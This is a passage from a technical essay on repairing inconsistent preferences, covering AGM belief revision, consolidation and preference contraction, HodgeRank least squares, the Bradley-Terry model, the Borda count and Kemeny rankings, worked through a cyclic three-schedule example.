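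Gärdenfors proposed a more intuitive guide, which ranks the beliefs themselves by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant the person would be to give them up. A law of nature, for example, is usually more entrenched than a single observation. To revise by p, the person keeps every belief more entrenched than ¬p, adds p, and draws the consequences. This method produces exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates.

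### How much minimal change the theory contains

The vacuity postulate requires a person to keep all their beliefs when new information is consistent with them. But when the information conflicts with their beliefs, they can satisfy all eight AGM postulates by forgetting everything except the new information and its consequences. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott calls such revisions amnesic and argues that minimal change is much less central to AGM than its proponents, including Rott himself, have claimed.

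It is hard to say which of two revisions changes less. Suppose two people believe that the alarm is off and the door is locked, and then learn that the alarm is on. The first now believes only that the alarm is on, while the second also still believes that the door is locked. The second keeps more of the old beliefs, but also gains a belief that the first doesn't, "the alarm is on and the door is locked". The first loses "the alarm is off or the door is locked", which the second keeps. Each has made a change that the other hasn't, and Rott proves that this is true of any two different revisions by information that contradicts the old beliefs. Counting the changes doesn't settle the matter here either, because two yes-or-no facts can make 16 statements with different meanings, and each person's new belief set differs from the old one on eight of them.

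The rule of giving up the least entrenched belief fails too. Suppose the alarm can only be switched on when the door is locked, so a person's belief that "if the alarm is on, the door is locked" is very firmly entrenched. They are less sure that the alarm is off, and least sure that the door is locked. They are at least as sure of "if the door is locked, the alarm is off" as they are of "the alarm is off", because "the alarm is off" implies it. Now they learn that the alarm is on. They can't keep both "the door is locked" and "if the door is locked, the alarm is off". AGM keeps the first, even though it is less entrenched, because it follows from the new information and the firmly held rule about the alarm.

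One defence of minimal change is that contraction only removes beliefs, so it is clear when one contraction loses less than another. Rott replies that this comparison fails once the person adds the new information, because whoever has kept more old beliefs also acquires more new ones. AGM also has a Recovery postulate for contraction, which requires that giving up a belief and then adding it back restores everything. But Recovery doesn't rule out amnesic revision, and it has strange consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then says that she had a child, Recovery requires the person to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

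Another defence relies on the theorems that link the postulates to rankings. They show that every revision satisfying all eight postulates moves the person to the closest situations in which the new information is true, according to some ordering of situations. Rott answers that the ordering may be only a technical device, since the theorems don't show that "closest" means "with the least lost". This seems right, but a more modest defence remains, which is that someone with independent reason to trust a particular ordering can use AGM to apply it consistently. Rott's criticism concerns what AGM contains, not whether people should change their minds as little as possible.

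The view that Rott attacked is still common. In their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) describe minimal change as one of AGM's central ideas. But they note that the theory requires something like an entrenchment ranking and offers little guidance on how to get one from users or data.

Revisions of beliefs are hard to compare because a belief set contains every "and" and "or" statement that follows from it. This is less of a problem for preferences, because a designer can treat only comparisons such as "A over B" as statements and count how many each repair removes or reverses. Several repairs often tie for the fewest changes.

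### Data that start out inconsistent

Feedback data usually contain contradictions before anything new arrives, and a belief set can't represent this usefully. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. If someone believes both p and not p, then "p or the moon is made of cheese" follows from p, and together with not p it implies that the moon is made of cheese. The only inconsistent belief set is therefore the one that contains every sentence in the language, and it keeps no record of what the person originally believed.

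Transitivity alone has much the same effect on the schedule verdicts. A over B and B over C imply A over C, the reverse of the third verdict, C over A. Combining the other pairs of verdicts in the same way gives B over A and C over B, so the closed set contains all six possible comparisons. Someone with the opposite cycle (B over A, C over B and A over C) would end up with the same set, despite disagreeing with the first person about every pair.

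The Success postulate also fits preferences poorly. It gives new information priority over everything the person believed before, which makes sense for a reliable report about an alarm. But the 60 answers about schedules all come from the same person, and the last is no more authoritative than the first.

Logicians avoid the first problem by using a belief base, a set of separately held statements that doesn't automatically include their consequences. Two people can then agree on everything and still change their minds differently. Suppose one person has said only that schedule A is better than B and B is better than C, while another has also said that A is better than C. Both rank them A-B-C. If both stop preferring B to C, the first person no longer has any reason to prefer A to C, but the second still does.

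Consolidation, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1991, is the operation that fits preference data. It makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing some of its statements. One way to do this is to contract the base by a contradiction, which means removing enough statements that the rest no longer imply a contradiction. The remainders are then the maximal consistent subsets of the base, meaning that adding any other statement from the base would make them inconsistent.

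The base of three schedule verdicts has three such subsets, each with two verdicts. Keeping one subset gives the ranking A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Keeping only what two of them share leaves a single verdict, and keeping only what all three share leaves nothing, so the person would have no preferences about schedules. Each is a legitimate consolidation, and none adds a comparison that the person didn't make or imply. They differ in how they handle ties between the subsets.

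Consolidating the 60 answers is worse. A base is a set, so the 15 answers for A over B count as one statement, and so do the 5 for B over A. The person has answered each pair both ways, so the base contains all six comparisons and fits every ranking equally well. The designer can keep the answers separate by labelling each one with its question number. The answers that agree with a given ranking then form a maximal consistent subset. The subset for A-B-C has 36 answers and the one for C-B-A has 24, but both are maximal because adding any other answer to either would create a contradiction. Consolidation therefore doesn't by itself favour A-B-C, even though its subset is larger.

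Consolidation can also handle answers that arrive one at a time. In semi-revision, the designer adds each new answer to the base and then consolidates, which may remove the new answer itself. Semi-revision drops the Success postulate but still requires a way to decide which statements are worth more.

### Maximal coherent subsets in practice

*Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) applies the same idea to software that learns a user's tastes by asking questions. Its example is choosing a pizza. The software assumes that the user scores each pizza as w times its flavour plus (1 − w) times its cheapness, and tries to find the weight w. Cheese gets 5 for flavour and 9 for cheapness, fish 8 and 4, ham 7 and 7, and duck 10 and 0. Each answer restricts the possible weights, and a set of answers is coherent if some weight fits them all.

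Suppose the true weight w is 0.6, which makes ham the best choice. The user correctly says that ham is better than cheese, which requires w to be above 0.5, and that cheese is better than fish, which requires w to be below 0.625. The user also says, by mistake, that duck is better than ham, which requires w to be above 0.7. These answers contain no cycle and give the ranking duck, ham, cheese, fish, but no value of w can produce it. The preference for ham over cheese is compatible with either of the others, so there are two maximal coherent subsets, each with two answers. Nothing in the answers shows that the subset with duck is the wrong one.

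Whether preferences need repair can therefore depend on the designer's choice of model, and Adam and Destercke found that a wrong model is easier to spot than a wrong answer. In one test, the user put a weight of 0.7 on whichever criterion an option scored higher on, while the software assumed fixed weights. The answers split into two separate groups of about the same size, one near a weight of 0.3 and the other near 0.7. In another test, the model was right but only three of the six answers were correct. This produced four overlapping subsets, and the errors were hard to find. The largest subset had four answers, so keeping it would have preserved at least one error.

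Finding all the maximal coherent subsets is also NP-hard in general, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the number of answers. Adam and Destercke reduce it by approximating the sets of possible weights with boxes. To choose between the subsets, they suggest asking users how confident they are in each answer, which adds information that the comparisons lack.

### Removing a preference

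Hansson's 1995 paper *Changes in preference* applied ideas from belief revision to preferences. According to the summary in *Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, Hansson's paper distinguishes four kinds of change: giving up a preference, adopting one that conflicts with others, adding an option to the choice, and removing an option from it. Hansson measures the size of a change by counting the comparisons that appear in the old preferences or the new ones, but not both.

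Giving up one preference usually means giving up others. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, Alice ranks four fruits from best to worst as apple, pear, orange, banana. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer bananas to apples. Dropping "apple over banana" isn't enough, because it still follows from "apple over pear" and "pear over banana", and also from "apple over orange" and "orange over banana". She must also drop at least one comparison from each pair, which makes at least three in total. In general, removing "X over Y" from a transitive set of strict preferences also requires removing at least one other comparison for every option ranked between X and Y.

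Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, found four minimal ways to remove the comparison between the first and last of four ranked items. The table applies each one to Alice's preferences and then adds her new preference for bananas over apples.

| Comparisons removed along with "apple over banana" | Alice's new ranking |
|---|---|
| apple over pear, apple over orange | pear, orange, banana, apple |
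| pear over banana, orange over banana | banana, apple, pear, orange |
| apple over pear, orange over banana | pear, banana, apple, orange |
| apple over orange, pear over banana, pear over orange | orange, banana, apple, pear |

The last option removes four comparisons instead of three. Mindolin and Chomicki still count it as minimal, because restoring any of the removed comparisons would mean removing others or bringing back "apple over banana". Alechina and colleagues count only the options that remove the fewest comparisons, which still leaves three options. Each gives Alice a different favourite or a different last choice, and all three are equally far from what she originally stated.

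Alice would probably endorse the ranking with bananas first, since the news was about how healthy they are. Alechina and colleagues' algorithm for removing a preference would choose it too, because it always removes the comparisons that put the lower option beneath something else. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of options. But if Alice had instead heard that apples were contaminated, she would still have come to prefer bananas to apples, and she would presumably want apples last. The algorithm would still have put bananas first and apples second, because the new comparison doesn't include her reason for making it.

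Given this ambiguity, Mindolin and Chomicki have the system propose a minimal change, because they don't expect users to list every preference they want to drop. The system shows the user the effects of the change and lets them undo it or protect preferences they want to keep. This takes more of the user's time, but it checks whether the user would endorse the repair.

Finding the smallest change is computationally harder when removing several preferences at once. Alechina and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, even when all the preferences are judgments that two options are equally good. They model revision by a set of preferences on Hansson's consolidation, pooling the old and new comparisons and then removing as few as possible to eliminate the contradictions.

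### Revising a ranking

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, ask how a person should change an existing ranking when they have to accept a comparison that conflicts with it. In their main example, someone has said that 1 is better than 2 and that 2 is better than 3, which implies that 1 is better than 3. They must now accept that 3 is better than 1. They have to drop the inferred preference for 1 over 3, and they can't keep both stated comparisons, because together those imply it. The result depends on which of the two they value more.

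| More important comparison | What the person keeps | Revised preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 1 over 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 over 3 | 2 over 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Neither | Neither | 3 over 1, with no view about 2 |

Haret and Wallner exclude results that contain unsupported comparisons. For example, the person can't end up with only "3 over 1" and "3 over 2", because "3 over 2" is in neither the old ranking nor the new information and doesn't follow from anything they kept. "3 over 2" is allowed in the ranking 3, 1, 2 because it follows from "3 over 1" and "1 over 2".

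All three results tie under Hansson's measure, at four changes each. Changing to 3, 1, 2 removes "2 over 3" and "1 over 3" and adds "3 over 1" and "3 over 2". Changing to 2, 3, 1 also removes two comparisons and adds two. Leaving only "3 over 1" removes three and adds one.

In their 2022 paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner use the example of a streaming service that has to show a user three films in order, so it needs a complete ranking. The service ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy, then learns that the user prefers the comedy to the arthouse film. Three rankings fit this new preference. Two of them reverse two pairs each from the old order, and the third (comedy, biopic, arthouse) reverses all three. Choosing the ranking with the fewest reversals rules out the third but leaves the other two tied.

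The service can't avoid the choice by storing both rankings as one set of comparisons. They share only one comparison, comedy over arthouse, and the ranking that reverses everything also satisfies it. Haret and Wallner prove that every distance-based method has the same problem if the distance meets a few natural conditions, such as growing with the number of reversed pairs.

Their own method requires a ranking, by importance, of the comparisons between neighbours in the old order. It starts with the new information and every old comparison that isn't part of a loop with it. It then adds the neighbour comparisons from most to least important, skipping any that would complete a loop. Suppose the old order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the new information is that 3 is better than 1, and "1 over 2" is the most important comparison. Option 4 is in no loop, so it stays last. The method adds "1 over 2" and then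 skips "2 over 3", which would complete a loop. The result is 3, 1, 2, 4.

The central result of the 2022 paper is a representation theorem. It concerns rules that turn a complete ranking and some new comparisons into another complete ranking, and it has four postulates:

1. If the new information is consistent, the result satisfies it and is built only from it and from comparisons in the old ranking.
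2. If the new information contradicts itself, the old ranking stays as it is.
3. Equivalent statements of the same preferences lead to the same result.
4. If the result of a revision is consistent with some further information, then revising by both pieces of information together gives that same result with the further information added.

According to the theorem, a rule satisfies these postulates if and only if some strict ranking of the adjacent comparisons produces all its results by the method just described. The 2021 version allows ties in the ranking, so the result can have gaps. It also requires that a second piece of information not rule out combinations of old comparisons that the first left open.

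The 2022 theorem also needs a qualification, because its proof assumes that the method always produces a complete ranking. It does when the new information is a single comparison, but it may not when there are several. Suppose the person again starts with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and has to accept both "3 over 1" and "4 over 2". If "1 over 2" and "3 over 4" are more important than "2 over 3", the method keeps the first two and rejects the third. Option 3 is then first and option 2 last, but nothing determines the order of 1 and 4. The result for a single new comparison, including the original example, is unaffected.

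### Ranking the comparisons

The theorem implies that a designer who follows the postulates for minimal repair acts as if some comparisons mattered more to the person than others, whether or not the person has said so. Haret and Wallner give two simple default rankings of the comparisons. One treats all adjacent comparisons as equally important, and in the example it leaves only "3 over 1". The other gives priority to comparisons nearer the top of the old order, which produces 3, 1, 2. Both defaults satisfy the 2021 postulates, but neither uses any evidence about what the person cares about.

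The schedule data offer one possible source of evidence, the number of answers on each side. If the designer treats all three verdicts alike and drops the one with the narrowest majority, C over A, the result is A-B-C. But suppose the designer starts with A-B-C and treats "C over A" as new information. Success then requires accepting that verdict, even though it is the weakest of the three. Going by the same counts, the designer keeps "A over B" and drops "B over C". The result is C-A-B, which contradicts 26 of the 60 answers, compared with 24 for A-B-C.

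Answer counts are unavailable when each pair comes up only once. When they are available, they measure how regularly someone chooses one option over another, which may differ from how much the choice matters. A worker might pick A over B nearly every time because A starts ten minutes later, but waver between C and A because one leaves time for their children and the other for a sick parent. Dropping "C over A" because of its narrow majority would then use the weakest evidence to settle the choice that matters most to them.

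A designer could ask the person directly which comparisons matter more, using a method from Haret and Wallner's proof. To find out whether someone with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 cares more about "1 over 2" or "3 over 4", the designer tells them to accept that 2 is better than 3 and 4 is better than 1. Keeping both comparisons would then create a cycle, so the one they keep is the more important. Haret and Wallner connect such rankings of comparisons with the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to use second-order preferences to settle conflicts between preferences.

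The answers to these questions may also be inconsistent. Someone might give up "2 over 3" to keep "1 over 2", and give up "3 over 4" to keep "2 over 3", but give up "1 over 2" to keep "3 over 4". The postulates exclude this pattern because they require the ranking of comparisons to be transitive. The designer would have to repair that ranking before using it to repair the original preferences.

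## Repair by fitting one score to each option

Fitting one score to each option spreads the contradiction over all the comparisons, so the designer doesn't have to decide which comparisons matter least and drop them. The designer chooses the scores so that their differences match the person's answers as closely as possible. The two main methods are least squares and the Bradley-Terry model. On the schedule data, both rank the options A-C-B, which goes against the majority of the person's answers on two of the three pairs.

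### Least squares and HodgeRank

Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, traces the least-squares method to the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Horst in 1932. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed it into HodgeRank, which also analyses what the scores leave out. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes the same technique for repairing a single agent's preferences.

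HodgeRank treats comparisons as a flow on a graph. Each option is a point, a line joins each pair that the person has compared, and the flow along the line is the strength of the preference. For the schedules, we can use the margin as the flow, which is the share of answers for one option minus the share for the other. The margins are 0.5 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A.

A flow is consistent if every margin is a difference between two scores. Like all score differences, the margins round a loop then add up to zero, but the person's margins add up to 0.8. HodgeRank therefore looks for the scores that minimise

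Σ m_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

where Y_ij is the stated margin of i over j, m_ij is the number of times the person compared them, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the person has compared every pair equally often, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. A gets (0.5 − 0.1)/3 = 0.133, C gets (0.1 − 0.2)/3 = −0.033, and B gets (0.2 − 0.5)/3 = −0.100.

| Pair | Stated margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
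|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| B over C | 0.200 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| C over A | 0.100 | −0.167 | 0.267 |
| Sum of squares | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.213 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, with the same amount on every pair. It is orthogonal to the fitted part, so their sums of squares add up to the total, and the cycle accounts for 71% of that total (0.213 of 0.300).

Although the person chose B over C 12 times in 20, C now ranks above B because least squares also uses indirect evidence. The direct answers put C below B by 0.2. But C beat A by 0.1 and A beat B by 0.5, so the indirect comparison through A puts C above B by 0.6. Least squares gives the direct answers twice the weight of the indirect comparison, so C ends up ahead by 2/3 × (−0.2) + 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.067.

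Squaring the errors spreads the adjustment evenly, because one large error then adds more to the total than several small ones with the same sum. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the absolute errors, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. On the schedule data, however, that method doesn't produce a unique ranking, because any way of dividing the excess of 0.8 among the three pairs gives the same total error. Putting it all on C over A gives the ranking A-B-C, and putting it all on B over C gives C-A-B.

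### What the remainder shows

Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", and they use the size of the remainder as that certificate. If the remainder is small, the scores explain most of what people said. If it is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycles. By that standard, the 71% remainder for the schedules is a reason not to rely on the ranking A-C-B.

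The remainder has two parts. The curl part comes from inconsistencies within sets of three options that people have compared with one another. The harmonic part comes from longer loops around comparisons that nobody made. Suppose a person compares only four pairs of schedules, and prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. No three of the schedules have all been compared with one another, so the remainder is entirely harmonic. If the designer then asks about A and C, the loop splits into two triangles. Their inconsistencies add up to that of the original loop whatever the person answers, so at least one triangle must be inconsistent. With only three schedules and no missing comparisons, the remainder is all curl.

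If the inconsistency is mostly curl, the broad ranking may be sound even when the order of options ranked close together isn't. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, food lovers may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

To test individual pairs, they divide the total round a triangle by three times the score difference between two of its options. A result above 1 in absolute value means that the cycle affects that pair more than the scores do. They tried this on six films from a Netflix dataset, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. Only two results exceeded 1, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both were for *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of those two films also depended on how the margins were calculated. For the schedules, the results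 are 1.1 for A and B, 1.6 for A and C, and 4.0 for B and C, so none of the three pairs passes the test.

The cyclic share in the film data was 30% when the margins recorded only which film a customer rated higher, and 77% when they used differences in stars. The paper also reports a share of 115% for ratios of ratings. A share can't exceed 100% if the remainder and the whole are calculated with the same weights, so these figures should be treated with some caution.

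### The Bradley-Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Hamilton, Tawn and Firth collect the many arguments for using it. If λ_i is the score of option i, the earlier formula for the probability that i beats j can be written as

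p_ij = e^λ_i / (e^λ_i + e^λ_j)

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If W_i is the number of times the person chose option i, and m_ij is again the number of comparisons, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

Σ W_i λ_i − Σ m_ij log(e^λ_i + e^λ_j)

The first sum runs over options and the second over pairs. The formula depends on the answers only through each option's total wins. At the maximum, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number.

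A has 24 wins, C has 19 and B has 17. The fitted scores are 0.271, −0.068 and −0.203, so the order is A-C-B again. The model gives A a 62% chance of beating B, but the person chose A 75% of the time. It gives C a 53% chance of beating B, but the person chose C 40% of the time. On every pair, the person gave about 2.7 more answers in the direction of the cycle than the fitted scores predict. This almost exactly matches the HodgeRank remainder, a margin of 0.267, which corresponds to 2.67 answers out of 20.

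The scores depend only on each schedule's total wins, so people who answer very differently can receive the same scores. For example, reversing three of the answers for A over B, three for B over C and three for C over A makes each schedule lose three wins and gain three, so the scores stay the same.

| Pair | Original answers | After reversing three per pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15 to 5 | 12 to 8 |
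| B and C | 12 to 8 | 9 to 11 |
| C and A | 11 to 9 | 8 to 12 |
| Majority verdicts | a cycle | A-C-B |
| Cyclic share in HodgeRank | 71% | 4% |

The second person wavers but has a clear ranking, which the scores describe well. The first person gets the same scores, even though that person's majority verdicts form a cycle. A designer who keeps only the scores can't tell the two people apart, so it is worth also keeping the remainder, the part of each person's preferences that the scores don't fit.

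The model also requires that, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other (Ford 1957, cited by Hamilton and colleagues). If the person had chosen A in all 40 of its comparisons, raising A's score would always have improved the fit, so no finite score would have been best. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* suggests reporting the share of comparisons an option would be expected to win if it met every other option equally often, which is meaningful even when the scores aren't finite. Least squares on margins gives finite scores even in this case, and Csató notes that its ranking is unique as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

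### The link to the Borda count

Ranking options by total wins is a very old voting rule, the Borda count. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none, so a candidate gets one point for each rival the voter ranks below it. If the person's 60 answers came from 20 rounds with changing rankings, as in the earlier illustration, treating each round as a voter gives A 24 points, C 19 and B 17, the same as their win totals.

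Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit orders options by Borda count when every pair is equally likely to be compared and the scores are otherwise unrestricted. They define the Borda count as the average probability that an option beats the others. Their result includes a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite solution. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the proof without the penalty.

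If the model gives X a higher score than Y, it must also give X a better chance than Y against every other option, and a better than even chance against Y itself. X's expected wins are therefore higher than Y's. Since expected wins match actual wins, X must also have won more often. The same argument in reverse shows that the option with more wins gets the higher score.

Borda ranking can place an option below one it beats by majority, even when the majorities are consistent. Suppose a person chooses A over B 11 times in 20, A over C 11 times in 20, and B over C every time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But B has 29 wins and A has 22, so both methods put B first. Jiang and colleagues note that an option that beats every other by majority is guaranteed only to rank above one that loses to every other.

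Whether B should come first depends on what produced the counts. If the person has one fixed utility for each schedule and makes random errors, B's perfect record against C is evidence that B is very good, and A's narrow win over C is evidence that A isn't, so it makes sense to combine the two. If the person always picks B over C because of a trivial but obvious difference, the perfect record is weak evidence of how B compares with A.

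The result also depends on which options are on the list. With all three schedules, A ranks above C. If B is removed, the only relevant answers are the 11 for C and the 9 for A, so C ranks first.

### How often the designer asks about each pair

Suppose the designer asks about C and A 200 times instead of 20, and the person still chooses C 55% of the time, or 110 times. The answers about the other two pairs stay the same. Least squares now gives the direct answers about C and A ten times as much weight as before.

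| | 20 questions about C and A | 200 questions about C and A |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.133 | 0.019 |
| Score of B | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Score of C | −0.033 | 0.081 |
| Ranking | A-C-B | C-A-B |

C now scores 0.062 above A, and A scores 0.119 above B, though the person hasn't changed their mind. With 20 questions per pair, the direct answers about C and A had two thirds of the weight and the route through B had one third. Asking 200 questions about C and A raises the direct answers' weight to 20/21. A and C tie at 70 questions about that pair, and C leads beyond that. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same new order.

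If one set of scores fit the person's preferences for every pair, the number of questions about each pair would affect only how precisely the designer could estimate the scores. With a cycle, no set of scores fits every pair, and the weight given to each pair determines which pairs fit badly. The designer could restore A-C-B by giving every pair equal weight, but then a pair that came up twice would count as much as one that came up 200 times.

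More data doesn't solve the problem either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average gap between the true choice probabilities and the model's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In a simulation with 16 options, they altered consistent choice probabilities so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the model's scores were close to the best-fitting ones, but its predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the unaltered data.

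For chatbots, the proportions usually depend on which answers the current model tends to write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward for an answer can therefore change when the model changes, even if people's preferences stay the same.

Going back to simple win totals wouldn't help. In the data with 200 questions, wins minus losses are +16 for C, −6 for B and −10 for A. A is last, although it beat B 15 to 5, because most of its comparisons were with C. Csató proves that some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable, because no scoring method meets two reasonable requirements in general. The first is that the order of two options shouldn't depend on comparisons that involve neither of them. The second is that an option with results at least as good as another's, against opponents at least as strong, should rank at least as high, and strictly higher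 if any result is better or any opponent is stronger. The conflict disappears when every pair is compared equally often.

Equal numbers of comparisons per pair also make it safer to combine data. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) shows that if two sets of comparisons have the same structure and least squares ranks X above Y in both, it also ranks X above Y in the combined data. A designer who can choose the questions therefore has good reason to ask about every pair equally often.

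### What the projection guarantees

Least squares has a guarantee that comes from the geometry of consistent margins, which are margins that equal differences between scores. The sum of two sets of consistent margins is also consistent, because their scores can be added. Multiplying the margins by any number also keeps them consistent. The consistent margins therefore form a linear subspace. For three schedules, this is the plane on which the margins for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero.

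HodgeRank projects the stated margins Y onto the nearest point P of this plane. The line from Y to P is perpendicular to the plane. If T is any consistent set of margins, the line from P to T lies within the plane, so the three points form a right-angled triangle and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖Y − T‖² = ‖Y − P‖² + ‖P − T‖²

The repaired margins are therefore never further from any consistent truth than the stated margins are. The squared distance falls by exactly the size of the cyclic part, which is 0.213 for the schedules. If the person has a consistent hidden preference on this scale, repair reduces the drift from it, measured as squared distance, even if the designer doesn't know what it is. The earlier theorem about incoherent forecasts works similarly. Choosing the nearest ranking doesn't have this guarantee, because rankings don't form a subspace.

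A similar result holds for the Bradley-Terry model when closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities follow a Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities are at least as close to them as the observed ones are, because the fit reproduces every option's total wins.

But a repair can reduce the total distance and still introduce a new mistake. Suppose the person's true margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.3 for A over C.

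| Pair | True margin | Stated margin | Repaired margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.233 |
| B over C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.067 |
| C over A | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.167 |
| Squared distance from the truth | 0 | 0.260 | 0.047 |

Repair removes over four fifths of the squared distance and corrects the order of A and C, but it also reverses B and C, which the person's answers had right. A lemma in Pukdee and colleagues shows that repair can't reverse a pair if the error in its repaired difference is smaller than the true difference. For A and B the error is 0.033 and the true difference is 0.2, so their order is safe. For B and C the error is 0.167, which is larger than the true difference of 0.1. A designer can't run this check without knowing the true differences, but it shows that close pairs are most at risk.

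The guarantee also holds only for the weights used in the fit. Suppose there are 200 questions about C and A, and the truth is 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. Repair reduces the weighted distance, as guaranteed, but if the designer cares about all three pairs equally, the squared distance rises from 0.40 to 0.49.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure preferences. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model and chooses A over B and B over C 75% of the time will choose A over C 90% of the time. The margins are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and because the first two don't add up to the third, HodgeRank would find a small cycle in consistent preferences. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the margin removes this cycle for anyone who follows the model. For the schedule data, it gives the same order, A-C-B, and a cyclic share of 69%.

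Most importantly, the guarantee is useful only if what the person wants is consistent. The inequality holds for every point on the plane, but if someone's ranking changes with their mood, there may be no point that matches what they want. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the stated answers the repair contradicts. The repaired ranking, A-C-B, contradicts 28 of the 60 answers, four more than necessary.

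### Keeping the cyclic part

Some researchers keep the cycles instead of discarding them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the Bradley-Terry score difference. Each response gets a score r and a list of numbers v, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

r_i − r_j + v_i · W v_j

where W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when i and j swap places. This term doesn't have to add up to zero round a loop, so it can represent a cycle. An earlier model used only the cyclic term, and Huang and colleagues prove that it can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Adding the score solves this, since a high enough score beats all of them. The combined model was more accurate than either part alone on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23% in one case.

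This model predicts comparisons better, but it doesn't determine which option to choose when the comparisons form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes choosing at random from a mixture of options that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the schedules, this means choosing C 62.5% of the time, A 25% and B 12.5%. Asking more questions about C and A wouldn't change these percentages as long as the person still chose C over A 55% of the time.

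The mixture is also more stable when preferences are close to a balanced cycle. In the paper's example, three groups of people of nearly equal size create a cycle among three responses. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model gives the first response the highest score, and the chatbot always chooses it. If that group is slightly larger, the chatbot always chooses the second response. In both cases, the mixture chooses each response about one third of the time. This suits a chatbot that answers many people, but someone who has to sign up for one work schedule would be choosing it at random.

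## Repair by finding the nearest consistent ranking

A designer who needs only an order, not scores, can look for the nearest ranking, which is the one that contradicts the fewest of the person's answers. On the schedule data this is A-B-C, which contradicts 24 of the 60 answers. The score-based order, A-C-B, contradicts 28. But the nearest ranking is hard to compute when there are many options, and several rankings often tie for nearest. It can also be further from the person's hidden preference than the original answers were.

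### Removing arrows from a graph

Preferences can be drawn as a graph in which each option is a point and each preference is an arrow from the better option to the worse one. A preference cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set. Once the cycles are gone, at least one ranking fits all the remaining arrows. *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009) restates the task of finding a minimum feedback arc set as putting the options in a line so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

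If every pair of options has an arrow in exactly one direction, the graph is a tournament. Removing a minimum feedback arc set from a tournament amounts to reversing the arrows in that set. In the running example, removing "C over A" leaves "A over B" and "B over C", which together imply "A over C", the reverse of the arrow removed.

*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) defines two versions of the nearest ranking. A Slater ranking agrees with as many arrows as possible, and a Kemeny ranking maximizes the total weight of the arrows it agrees with. The two coincide on a tournament if all arrows have the same weight.

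Reversing any one of the three schedule verdicts breaks the cycle, so three Slater rankings tie: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The Kemeny version breaks the tie by counting answers. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, splits the cost of a ranking into two parts:

answers contradicted = Σ (answers for the less popular side of each pair) + Σ (margins of the reversed verdicts)

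The first part is 5 + 8 + 9 = 22 for every ranking of the schedules, so only the second part differs between rankings. Each margin here is a difference between numbers of answers, such as 15 − 5 = 10 for A over B.

| Ranking | Verdicts it reverses | Total margin | Answers contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | C over A | 2 | 24 |
| C-A-B | B over C | 4 | 26 |
| A-C-B | B over C, C over A | 6 | 28 |
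| B-C-A | A over B | 10 | 32 |
| B-A-C | A over B, C over A | 12 | 34 |
| C-B-A | A over B, B over C | 14 | 36 |

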